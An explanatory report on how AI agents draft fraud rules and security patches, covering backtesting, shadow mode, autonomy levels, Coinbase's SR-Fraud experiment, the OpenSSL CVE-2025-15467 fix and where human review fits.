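# AI agents that draft fraud rules and patch vulnerabilities, and the human review they need

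## Fraud rules, security patches and the agents that write them

A fraud rule is a condition that makes a payment system block, flag or release a transaction. A patch is a code change meant to remove a vulnerability, a flaw in software that an attacker can exploit. Specialists at banks, payment companies and software projects have long written both by hand, and AI agents now write them too. An agent is a language model that plans and carries out a task over many steps, using tools such as a code editor, a database or a test runner.

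Fraud rules and security patches affect people who never see them. A badly written rule can turn away honest customers, and a badly written patch can break software that others depend on or leave a vulnerability open while everyone believes it is fixed. The usual safeguard is human review, in which a person examines a rule or patch and can reject it before it takes effect. How much review agent-written changes need depends on their quality, how well people can judge them, and how much harm comes from waiting for a reviewer.

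### A fraud rule from first signal to live system

*RIFF* (Martins, Bravo and colleagues, 2024) describes a typical rule system as tens to hundreds of simple rules, each aimed at one pattern of fraud. Merchants using the payment processor Stripe can write a rule in one line, which Stripe's *Fraud prevention rules* gives as `{action} if {attribute} {operator} {value}`. For example, a block rule with the condition `:card_country: != 'US'` refuses every card issued outside the United States. Stripe cites this rule as too broad. Adding a second condition, that Stripe's risk model rates the payment as elevated risk, spares many legitimate buyers.

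A longer Stripe guide shows how an analyst develops a fraud rule from the first signal, using an invented online shop and card brand, both fictional, with the card brand called Mallory. The shop's monitoring charts show declined Mallory payments climbing for several days, for a product that rarely sells in the region where people carry that card. The analyst breaks the payments down by product. Daily gift-card charges have risen from 521 to 6,153 in three days, stationery charges have barely changed, and the share of gift-card payments that customers dispute has risen fivefold. The analyst tries combinations of conditions until one separates the suspicious payments from the rest. The resulting rule blocks a payment if the card is a prepaid Mallory, the amount is above $20, the buyer is a guest, and the customer has made more than two charges within the hour.

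The analyst then backtests the proposed rule by running it over past transactions. Stripe's testing tool covers the last six months and counts the legitimate, fraudulent and already blocked payments that the rule would have affected. Analysts judge the results mainly by precision, the share of flagged payments that are fraudulent, and recall, the share of all fraudulent payments that the rule flags. If a rule flags 100 payments, 80 of them fraudulent, in a period with 400 fraudulent payments, its precision is 80% and its recall is 20%.

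A rule that works well on historical data can still go wrong on live traffic. Shadow mode guards against this by running the rule on live payments and recording what it would have done, without acting on them. *How to release fraud rules safely*, a guide from the fraud-prevention company Sardine, recommends at least a week in shadow mode for a new rule. Typing "score < 90" instead of "score > 90" can block 80% of traffic, and shadow mode exposes the mistake before any customer notices. On Stripe, the merchant sets the rule's share of traffic to 0% for shadow mode, then raises it, perhaps to 5%, and eventually to 100%. If something goes wrong, the merchant can lower the share again or disable the rule. Undoing a change after its release in this way is called a rollback.

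Even then, nobody knows exactly how good the rule is, because the usual sign of fraud is a chargeback, the reversal that follows when a cardholder disputes a payment, and chargebacks can take weeks to arrive. This wait to learn whether a transaction was fraud is called the label delay. In *We automated fraud rule deployment and our reaction cycle barely moved*, an engineer's account of work at Sardine, McCormack says that the backtest takes an hour and deciding whether to believe it takes days.

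### A patch from first signal to live system

OpenSSL is an open-source encryption library that much internet software relies on. In December 2025 it contained a classic flaw, a missing length check. AISLE, the security company whose automated analyzer found the flaw, describes it in *OpenSSL Stack Overflow*. An encrypted message in a format common in secure email carries a short, non-secret value called an initialization vector. OpenSSL set aside 16 bytes of memory for this value, then copied the whole value from the message without checking that it fit. The sender controlled the length, so a longer value would spill into neighbouring memory. This could crash the program, and it might let an attacker run their own code. OpenSSL copied the value before checking any keys, so the attacker didn't need one.

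The flaw is numbered CVE-2025-15467. A CVE is a public record of one vulnerability. Under the CVE Program's *CVE Numbering Authority (CNA) Operational Rules*, authorised organisations assign the numbers so that everyone can refer to the same flaw. According to *OpenSSL Security Advisory (updated text for CVE-2025-15467)* (Mraz, 2026), Stanislav Fort of AISLE reported the problem on 14 December 2025, and the developer Igor Ustinov wrote the fix. The fix, *Correct handling of AEAD-encrypted CMS with inadmissibly long IV* (Ustinov, 2026), deletes three lines and adds two. The new code copies at most 16 bytes and returns an error if the message holds more. Ustinov also added a test that gives OpenSSL an overlong value and requires decryption to fail cleanly.

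OpenSSL published its advisory on 27 January 2026, 44 days after the report, along with fixed versions that protect users only once the people who run the software install them. Two weeks later Jan Lübbe of the company Pengutronix reported that a second message type was also affected. OpenSSL widened its description of the flaw, but the versions to install stayed the same.

The overlong message in Ustinov's test can serve as a proof of vulnerability, which is an input or procedure that shows a flaw is real, for example by making the program crash. A plausible patch passes the available tests and stops the known proof of vulnerability, while a correct patch removes the cause of the flaw without breaking the software. A patch that rejected only the exact message in the test would be plausible but not correct, because every other overlong message would still get through. In *SoK*, a survey of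 language models in vulnerability research, Lbath, Suri and colleagues (2026) therefore treat passing the tests as necessary but not sufficient. In one study that they cite, about 7% of 4,080 security fixes by human developers also failed to remove the vulnerability fully.

In many open-source projects, contributors submit patches as pull requests, which are proposed code changes. A maintainer, someone responsible for the project, accepts (merges) or rejects each one.

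### What an agent adds to older automation

Both fields automated parts of this work before language models existed. Rule-mining programs derive fraud rules from past transactions with known outcomes. Martins and colleagues at the fraud-detection company Feedzai built one that trains a decision tree and turns each path through the tree into a candidate rule. It then keeps adding the most precise remaining candidate until the set wrongly flags 1% of legitimate cases. On private transaction data, rules mined this way caught 36% of fraud on average, compared with 16% for 13 rules that data scientists had tuned by hand. *ARMS* (Aparício, Barata and colleagues, 2020) works on existing rule sets instead. It matched the original performance of two clients' rule sets with about half of the rules in one case and a fifth in the other.

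In software security, a scanner searches code for suspicious patterns, and a fuzzer feeds a program huge numbers of malformed inputs to make it fail. These tools flag many possible vulnerabilities, a large share of them false, and Lbath and colleagues note that human experts still had to sort, prove and repair them. By AISLE's own account, the OpenSSL flaw had survived extensive fuzzing and code review.

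An agent can move between kinds of material and decide what to look at next, whereas a miner searches the columns of a table and a fuzzer searches the inputs of a program. *LLM-Based Agents for Software and Systems Security* (Nie, Guo and colleagues, 2026) describes a loop in which the agent observes the current state, picks an action such as running a scanner or drafting a patch, carries it out, and reasons over the result before choosing again. The agent can use stored notes to keep track of which hypotheses have failed. In repair work, it locates the fault, writes the patch and tests it as part of one cycle.

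*SR-Fraud* (Tan, Ma and Zhang, 2026) describes a system that combines old and new methods, and tests it on payment data from the cryptocurrency exchange Coinbase. Once a week, a language model analyzes the frauds that were missed and suggests conditions to try. An ordinary program assembles these into rules, checks each rule against payments whose outcome is known, and admits only those that clear a statistical threshold, so the model cannot put a rule into force by itself.

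Nie and colleagues reviewed 100 papers on security agents and concluded that researchers have built agents that can act, but have not yet set firm limits on the agents' authority or made it possible for others to audit their behaviour.

### Autonomy and correctness

Lbath and colleagues offer the most careful vocabulary for how much an agent does alone. They borrow the idea of levels from driving automation and define each level by the work left to the human.

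| Level | What the system can do |
|---|---|
| A0 | Nothing in the task |
| A1 | Advise a person, who performs every action |
| A2 | Carry out the specific steps that a person lays down |
| A3 | Plan and run the whole task, while a person still prepares each target or steps in when it gets stuck |
| A4 | Complete the task on a given target without any human intervention |
| A5 | Choose its own targets, work across many of them over long periods, and recover from its own failures |

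A second scale measures correctness as precision, the share of delivered results that the maintainer, the vendor or an independent reviewer finds to be right. It uses precision rather than recall because someone can check every result a system delivers, but nobody knows how many vulnerabilities it missed. At C0 most results are wrong, and at C1 most are right but each is still worth checking. At C2 results are right as often as an expert's, or about nine times in ten where no expert rate exists. C3 requires the same standard on code that experts and fuzzers had examined for years. A system's autonomy level counts only if the system reaches at least C1.

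Stripe's Radar Assistant, a language model inside the rule editor, is at A2. A merchant types a request, such as blocking payments above $1,000 from one card brand, and the assistant turns it into a rule that the merchant tests and adds. Lbath and colleagues use the word agent only from A3 upward, so they would class Radar Assistant as a drafting assistant rather than an agent. An agent is at A4 if it takes a vulnerability report, writes and tests a patch unaided, and opens a pull request. It is at A3 if someone has to set up each job or step in when it gets stuck.

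An agent that does the same and then deploys the patch on its own is also at A4. It reaches A5 only if it picks its own targets and keeps going over long periods. Having a person check the result afterwards does not lower the level, because the survey uses that check to measure correctness. An agent described as patching "without human intervention" may therefore still have a maintainer read every line before merging. The ratings do not cover deployment, so they do not determine whether a person should approve a patch before it reaches the live system. In November 2026 Lbath and colleagues rated patching at A4 with C2 for systems available to selected partners, and at A4 with C1 for systems that anyone can sign up for.

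The survey covers only software. The autonomy levels can be applied to fraud rules fairly easily, but the correctness levels fit poorly because a company often cannot find out whether the payments it blocked were fraudulent.

### Four places for a person

A person can approve each change, as a maintainer does when merging pull requests one at a time. Sardine recommends the same for fraud rules under the four-eyes principle, in which a second specialist checks the backtest, documentation and settings before release.

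A person can also approve a class of changes by deciding in advance what kind may go through and on what conditions. Software then admits any change that meets the conditions, so the person judges the conditions and may never see an individual change. The statistical threshold in Tan and colleagues' system could serve as such a condition. So could the rule Lbath and colleagues recommend, that operators merge automatic updates of third-party components once the tests pass.

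Sampling after release means checking some of the rules and patches that are already live. Sardine advises reviewing live rules every six to 12 months, and estimates that checking 50 to 100 hits by hand is usually enough to show whether a rule performs as expected. With exception handling, software does the routine work and alerts a person when something looks wrong, such as a rule suddenly blocking far more payments than it used to.

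Only approving each change is human review in the full sense, because a person reads the change before it takes effect. Sampling and exception handling begin after the change can do harm. They work to the extent that mistakes show quickly and can be undone easily, and fraud rules and patches differ a good deal on these points.

### How the two tasks differ

A company can switch off a fraud rule with a click, but the sales the rule refused in the meantime may be lost, and McCormack recalls cases in which reversing the damage took longer than dealing with the original attack. A company can also withdraw a patch from its own servers fairly easily. Replacing a patch shipped to other people is harder because every operator has to install the new version. Lbath and colleagues cite evidence that companies can need over half a year to get a client-software patch onto 90% of their machines. Rolling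 back a security patch also reopens the vulnerability, and attackers can study the published fix to find it. Anthropic's Mythos Preview model wrote browser exploits from public patches within hours.

Developers can test a patch sooner than a fraud rule. Before release, they can build the software, run its tests and replay the proof of vulnerability. People may later doubt that the patch is complete, as happened with OpenSSL's second message type, but anyone with the code can settle a specific doubt by running it. Testing a fraud rule requires waiting for payments to be labeled, a delay that Tan and colleagues set at two weekly cycles in their experiment. If the rule blocks payments, the labels may never arrive, because a blocked payment produces neither a chargeback nor a satisfied customer. Sardine describes exempting a small random share of payments from the block as a control group, but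 concedes that this is unlikely to work for most rules, especially those that decline few payments.

Errors in fraud rules and security patches also harm different people. A wrongly blocked payment hurts the customer and the merchant. Martins and colleagues say fraud systems usually have to keep the share of legitimate transactions they flag under 2%, because wrong flags erode trust and overwhelm the staff who review alerts. The company running the rule can see some of its own losses. A defective patch in a shared library affects every program that includes the library, and most of the people exposed will never have heard of the project.

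Fraudsters adapt to the rules themselves, and Aparício and colleagues name this kind of drift as a main reason why rules get worse with age. Fraud volume also varies. In the nine weeks of payments that Tan and colleagues replayed, confirmed frauds ran between 38 and 103 a week, except for one week with 235, including 206 from a single coordinated attack. A correct patch does not get worse as attackers adapt. Once OpenSSL checks the length, no crafted value can overflow that buffer, and the attacker has to find another flaw. NIST, the US standards agency, subtitles its *Guide to Enterprise Patch Management Planning* "Preventive Maintenance for Technology", a description that would not suit fraud work. In patching, defenders need to install the fix before someone exploits the flaw. A reviewer of patches can thus learn more before release than a reviewer of fraud rules, who can usually reverse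 a decision sooner.

### The kinds of evidence

Evidence on patching is much richer than evidence on fraud rules, largely because so much software is public and payment data are not. Tan and colleagues, for example, report their detection results only as differences from a baseline, and company policy limited what they could disclose about the underlying data. Experiments on known vulnerabilities or past transactions compare systems on identical cases, but they cannot reproduce an adversary who reacts to the change. Company accounts cover real use at scale, but the company chooses what to count. Lbath and colleagues grade self-reported results E1, their lowest evidence grade, results with checkable details E2, and independently confirmed results E3. Public records such as pull requests and advisories let outsiders trace what happened to a change, although a merged patch may still be wrong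 and most CVE records do not name the tool that found the vulnerability. Experiments with reviewers can measure how many bad changes people let through. Laws and project rules establish who has to check what, but other evidence is needed to determine whether the checking works.

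## How payment companies draft, test and release fraud rules with agents

Most public information about agents and fraud rules comes from companies that sell the tools, and some comes from companies that built their own. These companies explain their procedures in detail but publish few results. Sardine gives the fullest account of a release procedure. Chen Zamir, its head of fraud strategy, divides the work into six steps, each of which can catch a mistake that the earlier ones miss.

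### Six steps from backtest to monitoring

An analyst first backtests the proposed rule offline by running it as a query in the company's data warehouse, the database that holds past transactions. This weeds out rules that can't separate fraud from honest payments. Zamir wants teams to agree on a pass mark beforehand, so that analysts don't each apply their own. The mark should be higher for rules that block payments than for rules that only send them to a person for review. He suggests using the combined performance of all the current rules and models as a starting point. If they reach 80% precision and 2% recall together, a new rule should improve on both.

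The analyst then rewrites the query in the language of the rule engine, the software that checks live payments. Mistakes happen here because the warehouse and the rule engine rarely hold the same fields. For example, a counter such as "payments from this card in the past hour" is hard to reconstruct in a warehouse as it stood at the time of each payment. The second step is therefore to backtest the rule again in the rule engine, on the same transactions. If the two versions of the rule match different transactions, the translation is wrong.

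Such errors can be as small as the choice between two conditions that look equivalent. Stripe's *Changes to custom Radar rule evaluation* gives an example from before a change planned for May 2024. A rule blocking payments whose email domain `!=` notfraud.com let through payments with no email domain, while a rule blocking payments where `NOT` (email domain `=` notfraud.com) blocked them. In English, both rules mean "block everyone who isn't from notfraud.com". At a shop that often takes orders without an email address, the second rule could turn away many customers the first would accept.

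Expert review is the third step and the only one that calls for a second person. Besides checking the backtest, documentation and settings, the reviewer should consider what the data leave out, such as a holiday season or a product line the shop has just launched.

In the fourth step, the rule runs in shadow mode, and the team compares the number of live payments it matches with the number the backtest predicted. This can reveal that someone typed "<" instead of ">" in a score threshold, because the rule suddenly matches most of the traffic. The offline backtest can't catch this mistake if the original query had the sign right. The second backtest should catch it if it happened when the query was translated into a rule, and an attentive reviewer might notice it too. Shadow mode can catch it even if someone edits the rule after both checks. A team that skips shadow mode in an emergency should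 watch the live rule closely for 24 hours, especially in the first hour.

Reversing a rule that allows payments would instead let fraud through. The fraud-prevention company Ravelin warns in *Why rules are still relevant to fraud detection* that one misconfigured rule can block all traffic or let every transaction through, including fraud. On Stripe, an allow rule overrides every other rule and Stripe's own risk assessment.

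In the fifth step, people examine 50 to 100 of the payments that the rule matched in shadow mode and judge whether each was fraud, because a rule can match the expected number of payments and still match the wrong ones. If the rule's true precision is 80%, a random sample of 100 will usually give an estimate between about 72% and 88%, and a sample of 50 will usually give one between about 69% and 91%. Samples of this size can expose a rule that mostly hits honest customers, but they can't reliably distinguish an 80% rule from an 85% one. The estimate also depends on the reviewers' judgement, since nobody yet knows how most of these payments will turn out.

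The sixth step is long-term monitoring. An alert on the number of matches catches a rule that suddenly starts blocking large parts of the customer base. A gradual loss of accuracy is harder to detect, because the number of matches can stay the same while fraudsters move elsewhere and the rule matches more honest customers instead.

The delivery company DoorDash follows a similar sequence with a rule system it built for its own use. Jiang and Upadhyaya (2026) explain in *Fighting Fraud at Scale* that the system's backtests replay recorded data through the same engine that decides on live orders, so analysts don't have to translate rules between systems. After shadow mode, DoorDash can try several versions of a rule on separate groups of customers before gradually releasing one to everyone. Jiang and Upadhyaya say that teams can now create, shadow-test and release a rule in minutes, far less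 than the week in shadow mode that Zamir recommends.

### What the agents take over

Most commercial tools, like Stripe's Radar Assistant, start by turning a plain-language request into a rule. Incognia's *AI Rule Builder* describes one of the more ambitious tools, which takes a request such as blocking devices linked to account takeovers, chooses from more than 500 signals about devices and locations, and writes the complete rule. Incognia announced a second-quarter trial with selected partners. In *Use Lithic AI Assistant to Write Rules in Plain Language*, Jacobs and Mehta (2026) describe a different approach at the card-issuing company Lithic. Its assistant writes rules in TypeScript, a general-purpose programming language, so a Lithic rule is ordinary software that runs while a card payment waits for approval. Customers of the fraud-prevention company SEON can also describe a rule in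 plain language and then refine the result with further prompts or by hand, according to SEON's *Custom rules and parameters*.

These drafting tools write in the rule engine's own language. This can remove the need to translate a warehouse query into a live rule, but the tools have to translate English into a rule, and the two versions of the email-domain rule show how that can go wrong. *AI rule authoring*, from the manual for another rule engine, ezrules, recommends that analysts check whether an AI edit changed only the condition they asked it to change.

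Turning one sentence into one rule takes little planning, but some tools come closer to being agents because they look for problems on their own. *3 ways Unit21's AI for detection makes your risk and compliance rules* (Perelman, 2026) describes one that reads investigators' notes on past cases and looks for fraud that the existing rules miss and for rules that flag too many honest customers. It then recommends specific changes and cites the cases behind them. Unit21, which sells the system, requires an analyst to approve each change. Sardine's *Rules Engine* describes software that monitors live traffic for anomalies and recommends new rules. *AI Agents for Fraud Operations*, DeStigter's report on a Sardine webinar, describes agents that search for patterns in the background. The analyst starts the day with a proposed rule and the reasoning for it, and can challenge the agent before anything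 goes live. Stripe's *Reduce fraud without adding unnecessary friction at checkout* lists alerts that notify merchants of a spike in fraud and recommend a response.

| System | Suggests signals or patterns | Writes rules | Tunes rules | Who puts a rule into force |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unit21 | Yes, from case notes | Yes | Recommends changes | Analyst |
| Incognia | Yes, from its signal library | Yes | None described | Analyst |
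| Sardine | Yes, from live traffic | Yes | Recommends new rules as traffic changes | Customer's fraud team |
| Stripe | Alerts merchants to fraud spikes | Yes | Adjusts a draft on request | Merchant's owner, administrator or developer |
| Coinbase's signal search | Yes, from internal data | None described | None described | Analyst |

Agents now do much of the work before the first backtest and some of the monitoring after release. None of these companies describes an agent that activates a rule by itself. The ezrules manual rules out automatic activation and says the tool does not replace an analyst's review.

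But approval often falls short of the independent review in Zamir's third step. On Stripe, the person who asked for a rule can also test and add it. The rule then applies to all matching payments unless that person lowers its share of traffic. Stripe's activity log records who changed a rule over the past 180 days, which helps trace mistakes but doesn't prevent them. Incognia promotes the ability of anyone who can describe a threat accurately to deploy a sophisticated rule on their first day. But a newcomer is less likely than an experienced colleague to notice that the tool has picked the wrong signal. DoorDash, by contrast, builds approvals into its configuration system, with a separate approval process for each team.

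Unit21 also lets a running rule call an AI model to decide whether two names refer to the same party. Ordinary text matching can't connect Alphabet with Google, but Perelman says the model can. A reviewer can read such a rule without knowing which names it will match, so reading it is a weaker check than usual. Customers can send uncertain matches to an analyst.

Companies already let software change which payments they block without human approval of each change, as long as the software isn't writing rules. Stripe's risk model recalibrates itself to the merchant's chosen level of risk with no manual adjustment. In March 2026 Coinbase announced an automatic risk management policy that replaces static rules. Requiring a person to approve every agent-written rule is therefore stricter than how the industry treats its models, even though written rules are much easier to read.

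### Rule-making at Coinbase

Coinbase uses machine-learning models for long-term defence and rules for quick responses to active attacks. Its April 2026 post *Optimizing the Rule Creation Process for Fraud Prevention* describes how the company sped up rule creation. Coinbase rebuilt the data store behind its backtests and automated the updates required when the data format changes. It also gave analysts a standard notebook (a document that combines code with its results) backed by machine-learning libraries. Analysts can now go from spotting a pattern to releasing a rule in hours instead of days.

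That list includes no language model, and DoorDash likewise credits its faster releases to moving rules out of application code. Better data and simpler deployment can deliver much of the speed that sellers attribute to AI. The cryptocurrency news site Coinlive reports that Coinbase's backtests became more than ten times faster and that machine learning now recommends rule parameters. It also reports that Coinbase plans to generate rules automatically in response to events.

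*Search, Don't Browse*, a June 2026 post by Travis Li, Jeffrey Zhou and Shuo Deng at Coinbase, describes an agent that helps analysts investigate new scams. Analysts have to work out which useful signals the company already collects and which it still needs to build. The engineers built a tool that searches the company's event logs and its feature store, a catalogue of the data fields available to its models. An analyst describes the scam in plain English, gets back relevant signals and decides what to do with them. In the SR-Fraud experiment on Coinbase payments, a language model goes further and suggests the rule conditions.

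In *Automating Risk Model Retrain Loop with Agentic Skills*, the same three engineers, Deng, Li and Zhou, describe in more detail how agents retrain Coinbase's risk models in three stages. An agent first gathers confirmed frauds that the current model missed and looks for what they have in common. It then searches the feature store for signals that might have caught these frauds and ranks the signals in four tiers. Finally, it trains a baseline model, launches about 24 more training runs with different settings, and collects the results in a table.

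A person reviews the output of each stage before the next one starts, and the agent cannot deploy a model. Deng and colleagues say they put the checks between stages because the decisions there are complex and have large effects, while the agent can handle the individual tasks. At first the agent needed help even with those tasks, and its database queries often failed because they joined tables on the wrong field or used the wrong filter. Engineers corrected the queries by hand until they worked reliably, then saved them for the agent to reuse. This work concerns models, so it is only indirect evidence about rules, but an agent that drafts rules has to query the same kinds of tables.

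### What a backtest cannot know

McCormack's account of Sardine's own automation shows why faster drafting may achieve little. His team cut deployment from days to minutes, yet customers still needed days to stop an attack after spotting it. They spent most of that time checking a theory about the attack against the data. An analyst might find that a promising field is empty for a third of events and then have to find out why. Perhaps a supplier's connection failed months ago, or only newer versions of an app send the field, and often only a handful of people in the company know this.

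An agent without that knowledge can quickly make mistakes. DeStigter reports that Sardine once gave an agent a field of device identifiers without explaining that they depend on browser storage. Many people clear that storage, which makes the same device look like a new one. The agent kept flagging customers as bad actors because they seemed to have ten devices. Language models also come with assumptions about which countries look suspicious, which a global business has to correct with its own data.

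Even with sound data, the analyst may not know which past payments were fraudulent, because labels arrive late and some victims never report a scam. Stripe's backtest counts a payment as succeeded if nobody has refunded it or identified it as fraudulent yet. Missing labels are a particular problem for rules against new attacks. Suppose a rule matches 100 payments from last week, of which 80 were fraudulent, but cardholders have so far disputed only 20. The backtest will show a precision of 20% instead of 80%, and a team that trusts the figure will reject a good rule.

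The delay also gives the attacker more time to take the money. Ranjan (2017), in *Risk at Coinbase*, describes a scammer who buys cryptocurrency with someone else's bank details. The account holder disputes the purchase and Coinbase returns the money, but nobody can reverse the cryptocurrency transfer. Attackers get their information without this delay. DeStigter reports that in an attack on one Sardine client, the attacker's software responded to each refusal by changing its behaviour within milliseconds.

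The evidence excludes payments that the company blocked. Stripe warns that merchants testing an allow rule cannot know which previously blocked payments would have been fraudulent. A company that learns only from the payments it let through can keep a bad rule for years, because the rule blocks the payments that would have shown it was wrong.

McCormack worries most about leakage, in which information about the outcome gets into the test. Suppose a company closes accounts after confirming fraud, and its data warehouse stores only each account's current status. A rule that blocks payments from closed accounts will look almost perfect in a backtest but catch very little on live traffic, because the accounts are still open when the fraudulent payments arrive. Leakage can also occur when the period used to collect labels overlaps with the period used to evaluate the rule.

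A backtest like DoorDash's, which replays data as recorded at the time of each order, removes the first kind of leakage. Shadow mode can also reveal it, because a rule that depended on hindsight will match far fewer live payments than expected. Neither method supplies missing labels. McCormack warns that a rule with undetected leakage can pass review and start making automatic decisions immediately, so damage builds up within hours.

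Labels that analysts assign to past cases by hand can be unreliable too. When Sardine tried to use analysts' past decisions as the standard for its agents, it found that the decisions were inconsistent from case to case and departed from the written procedure. The company reached its accuracy targets only after cleaning up that standard. Agents that draft rules from old labels repeat any errors in them, and can do so many times a day.

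### Control groups and their cost

A company can estimate a rule's precision by letting through a control group of payments the rule would block, waiting long enough for chargebacks to arrive, and measuring the share that were fraudulent. Zamir considers this the most accurate method, though impractical for most rules.

For example, suppose a rule with 80% precision matches 1,000 payments a day, averaging $100 each, and the company lets 5% of them through. It collects 50 cases a day, but about 40 are frauds, worth $4,000 in total. If the rule matched only 20 payments a week, the company would let one through each week and need almost a year to collect 50 cases, by which time the fraud may have changed. Letting a larger share through would collect the cases sooner but admit more fraud.

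Fraudsters can also exploit the gap by trying again. If each attempt had an independent 5% chance of escaping the rule, someone who tried 20 times would have about a 64% chance of escaping it at least once. A merchant could use Stripe's traffic setting to create a control group by applying a rule to 95% of matching payments. The setting reduces the risk from repeated attempts by treating all attempts at one payment alike. It recognises them by the invoice or, if there is none, by the amount together with the customer or card. Without an invoice, a fraudster could still get another chance by changing the amount.

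Stripe also offers merchants an estimate that doesn't require their own control group. It runs experiments across its whole network to learn how often payments with a given risk score are legitimate, then applies those rates to the payments a merchant's rule blocked. This spreads the cost of the experiments over many merchants, but the estimate is based on payments with similar scores rather than the ones the rule blocked. A rule aimed at a new kind of fraud that Stripe's model underestimates would therefore look worse than it is.

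### Sellers' figures and public failures

Most of the published figures on AI-assisted rule-writing come from companies that sell the tools, and nearly all of them measure speed. Sardine (2025) says that customers using its AI rule builder cut the time to create a rule by 85%. Perelman says that Unit21's tool cuts the work from days to minutes. Neither says how often analysts reject a draft, or whether the finished rules catch more fraud than rules written by hand. DoorDash, which isn't selling its system, reports that it cut the time needed to safely release policy changes by more than 80%. It also reports lower fraud costs, but gives no figure and doesn't attribute any of the gains to agents.

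Regulators and companies do not appear to have published any case of harm that they trace to a fraud rule written by an AI agent. This may be because the tools are new and companies disclose little about their rules. The public failures involve older automated systems, and some were not caused by a rule.

In August 2025 PayPal's fraud screening reportedly broke down, and German banks stopped a large volume of its payments. The Paypers' *German banks halt EUR 10 billion in PayPal transactions over fraud* (2025) relays a report in the *Süddeutsche Zeitung*, which put the total above €10 billion without naming its sources. A banking source gave Reuters a range from hundreds of millions of euros to billions. In Business Recorder's *German banks halted 10 billion euros in PayPal payments on fraud concerns*, PayPal acknowledged a temporary service interruption that affected certain transactions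 and said it had resolved the problem. The incident shows what can happen when screening stops working, but it offers little evidence about the quality of the fraud rules.

US regulators have documented harm from fraud controls in more detail. The law firm Goodwin summarises one case in *National Bank Enters into Consent Orders with CFPB and OCC* (2023). A bank that paid out unemployment benefits for at least 19 states froze accounts when certain fraud controls were triggered. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) accused it of failing to give people accurate instructions for unfreezing their accounts. The bank's penalties totalled $36 million. A backtest would not have revealed the alleged problem, because backtests don't measure what customers can do after a freeze.

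The closest public case to a faulty fraud rule is Bank of America's. The bank paid unemployment benefits onto prepaid cards, and demand surged during the pandemic. It had a duty to investigate when cardholders reported unauthorised transfers. The CFPB (2022) states in its consent order that the bank used an automated "Fraud Filter" for these investigations from 28 September 2020 to 8 June 2021. According to the CFPB's case summary, *Bank of America, N.A.*, the bank came to rely solely on the filter, although it knew or should have known that the filter would make mistakes.

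According to the law firm Orrick's *CFPB, OCC issue consent orders against national bank* (2022), the CFPB alleged that the bank rejected claims and froze accounts based on the filter's result alone. The bank also allegedly applied the filter retroactively, taking back credits it had already granted permanently. In *Federal Regulators Fine Bank of America $225 Million Over Botched Disbursement*, the CFPB says that people whose accounts the bank wrongly froze had little recourse. The CFPB imposed $100 million of the $225 million in fines and ordered a redress process that it expected to cost the bank hundreds of millions more.

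## Experiments that test agent-written rules on past data

Sellers' figures measure how quickly agents write fraud rules, but not whether the rules catch more fraud. Researchers can test this with a replay, in which they run a system on past payments in order and hide each outcome until the company would have learned it. Few such tests exist. The most detailed is the SR-Fraud experiment, which Tan and colleagues at Coinbase and Ohio State University published in September 2026. A test at eBay and several studies of rules that detect cyberattacks help show how widely its findings apply.

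### How SR-Fraud admits a rule

In SR-Fraud, a language model scores each payment as it arrives. It assigns a risk level from 1 to 5 based on the payment, up to 15 of the customer's recent transactions and a summary of any sudden burst of activity. The system blocks payments at level 4 or 5. The scoring model never changes, but a separate agent helps write rules that correct borderline decisions. These rules can block certain payments at level 3 or release certain payments at level 4, so even a bad rule can't block a payment at level 1 or 2.

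Each week, a program gathers the confirmed frauds that got through and compares them with legitimate payments, field by field. The agent studies this comparison and proposes amount thresholds and up to about 30 other conditions that might separate fraud from honest payments. The program then combines each threshold with one or two of the other conditions, tests the combinations on payments with known outcomes, and adds at most five blocking rules to the live set. It also retests existing rules and can retire them.

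A new blocking rule has to pass a test of precision. The program counts only payments that the rule would newly block, so a rule gets no credit for fraud that the scoring model already stops. The observed share of frauds is not enough, because a small sample can be lucky. A rule that was right about 6 of 8 payments has the same observed precision as one that was right about 30 of 40, but much weaker evidence behind it. The program therefore uses the lower bound of a Wilson confidence interval, a standard estimate of how low the true precision could plausibly be. If a share p of n newly blocked payments were fraudulent, the bound is

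(p + z²/2n − z × √(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) ÷ (1 + z²/n)

The required confidence determines z, which is about 1.64 for 95% one-sided confidence. A rule can enter the live set only if its lower bound is above 1.15 times the scoring model's precision. If 48% of the payments the model blocks are fraudulent, the threshold is about 55%. At 95% confidence, a rule that matches 30 frauds in 40 payments has a lower bound of about 62% and passes, while one that matches six frauds in eight payments has a lower bound of about 46% and fails.

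In their main experiment, Tan and colleagues set z to 1.0, or only about 84% confidence. At that setting, six frauds in eight payments give a lower bound of about 58%, which meets the same threshold. Other requirements partly make up for this. A rule needs at least eight newly blocked payments, support from at least two separate weeks, and a good record on older data, where it may match no more than 2% of legitimate traffic.

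The program also tests many candidates, making 9,789 checks during the replay, some of them repeats. Ten candidates passed. Tan and colleagues acknowledge that they did not formally correct for this many attempts. If 1,000 candidates had a true precision exactly at the required minimum, about 160 would pass an 84% bound by luck alone. The other requirements would reject some of these, but it is unknown how many. When the researchers retested the candidates at roughly 95% confidence, the final set shrank from 11 rules to six but kept most of the gain in fraud caught. The overall result therefore does not depend on the looser setting, although which rules are selected does.

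In the experiment, rule changes took effect without human approval. For live use, Tan and colleagues describe an optional step in which a person reviews the week's rule changes before they take effect. The reviewer would have little work, since the main run added eight blocking rules in nine weeks. Payments would not have to wait for the review, because the scoring model would keep using the previous week's rules.

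### Nine weeks of Coinbase payments

The test data contain 16,140 payments, 813 of them fraudulent, from nine weeks of Coinbase traffic. Coinbase's existing checks had let every payment through, so the outcomes are known. To imitate the label delay, the rules for each week could draw only on outcomes from at least two weeks earlier. Tan and colleagues compared SR-Fraud with its own scoring model without learned rules, and with CatBoost, a widely used machine-learning model that combines many decision trees. They retrained CatBoost every month under the same delay.

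The table gives SR-Fraud's advantage in percentage points, with 95% confidence intervals in brackets. If an interval includes zero, the data are consistent with the two systems being equally good.

| SR-Fraud compared with | Precision | Recall | Share of fraudulent money caught |
|---|---|---|---|
| Its scoring model without learned rules | +5.4 (2.8 to 8.1) | +7.3 (4.0 to 10.7) | +19.3 (14.3 to 24.5) |
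| Retrained CatBoost, blocking 5% of payments | +0.3 (−4.7 to 5.1) | +8.1 (1.7 to 14.4) | +7.8 (0.6 to 15.2) |
| Retrained CatBoost, blocking as many payments as SR-Fraud | +3.1 (−1.8 to 7.6) | +3.7 (−2.8 to 10.4) | +1.9 (−5.4 to 9.1) |

The learned rules improved the scoring model. They caught about 59 more of the 813 frauds. Blocked payments rose by only about 18 because the rules also released some honest customers' payments. The extra frauds were large, so the gain in money is much bigger than the gain in recall.

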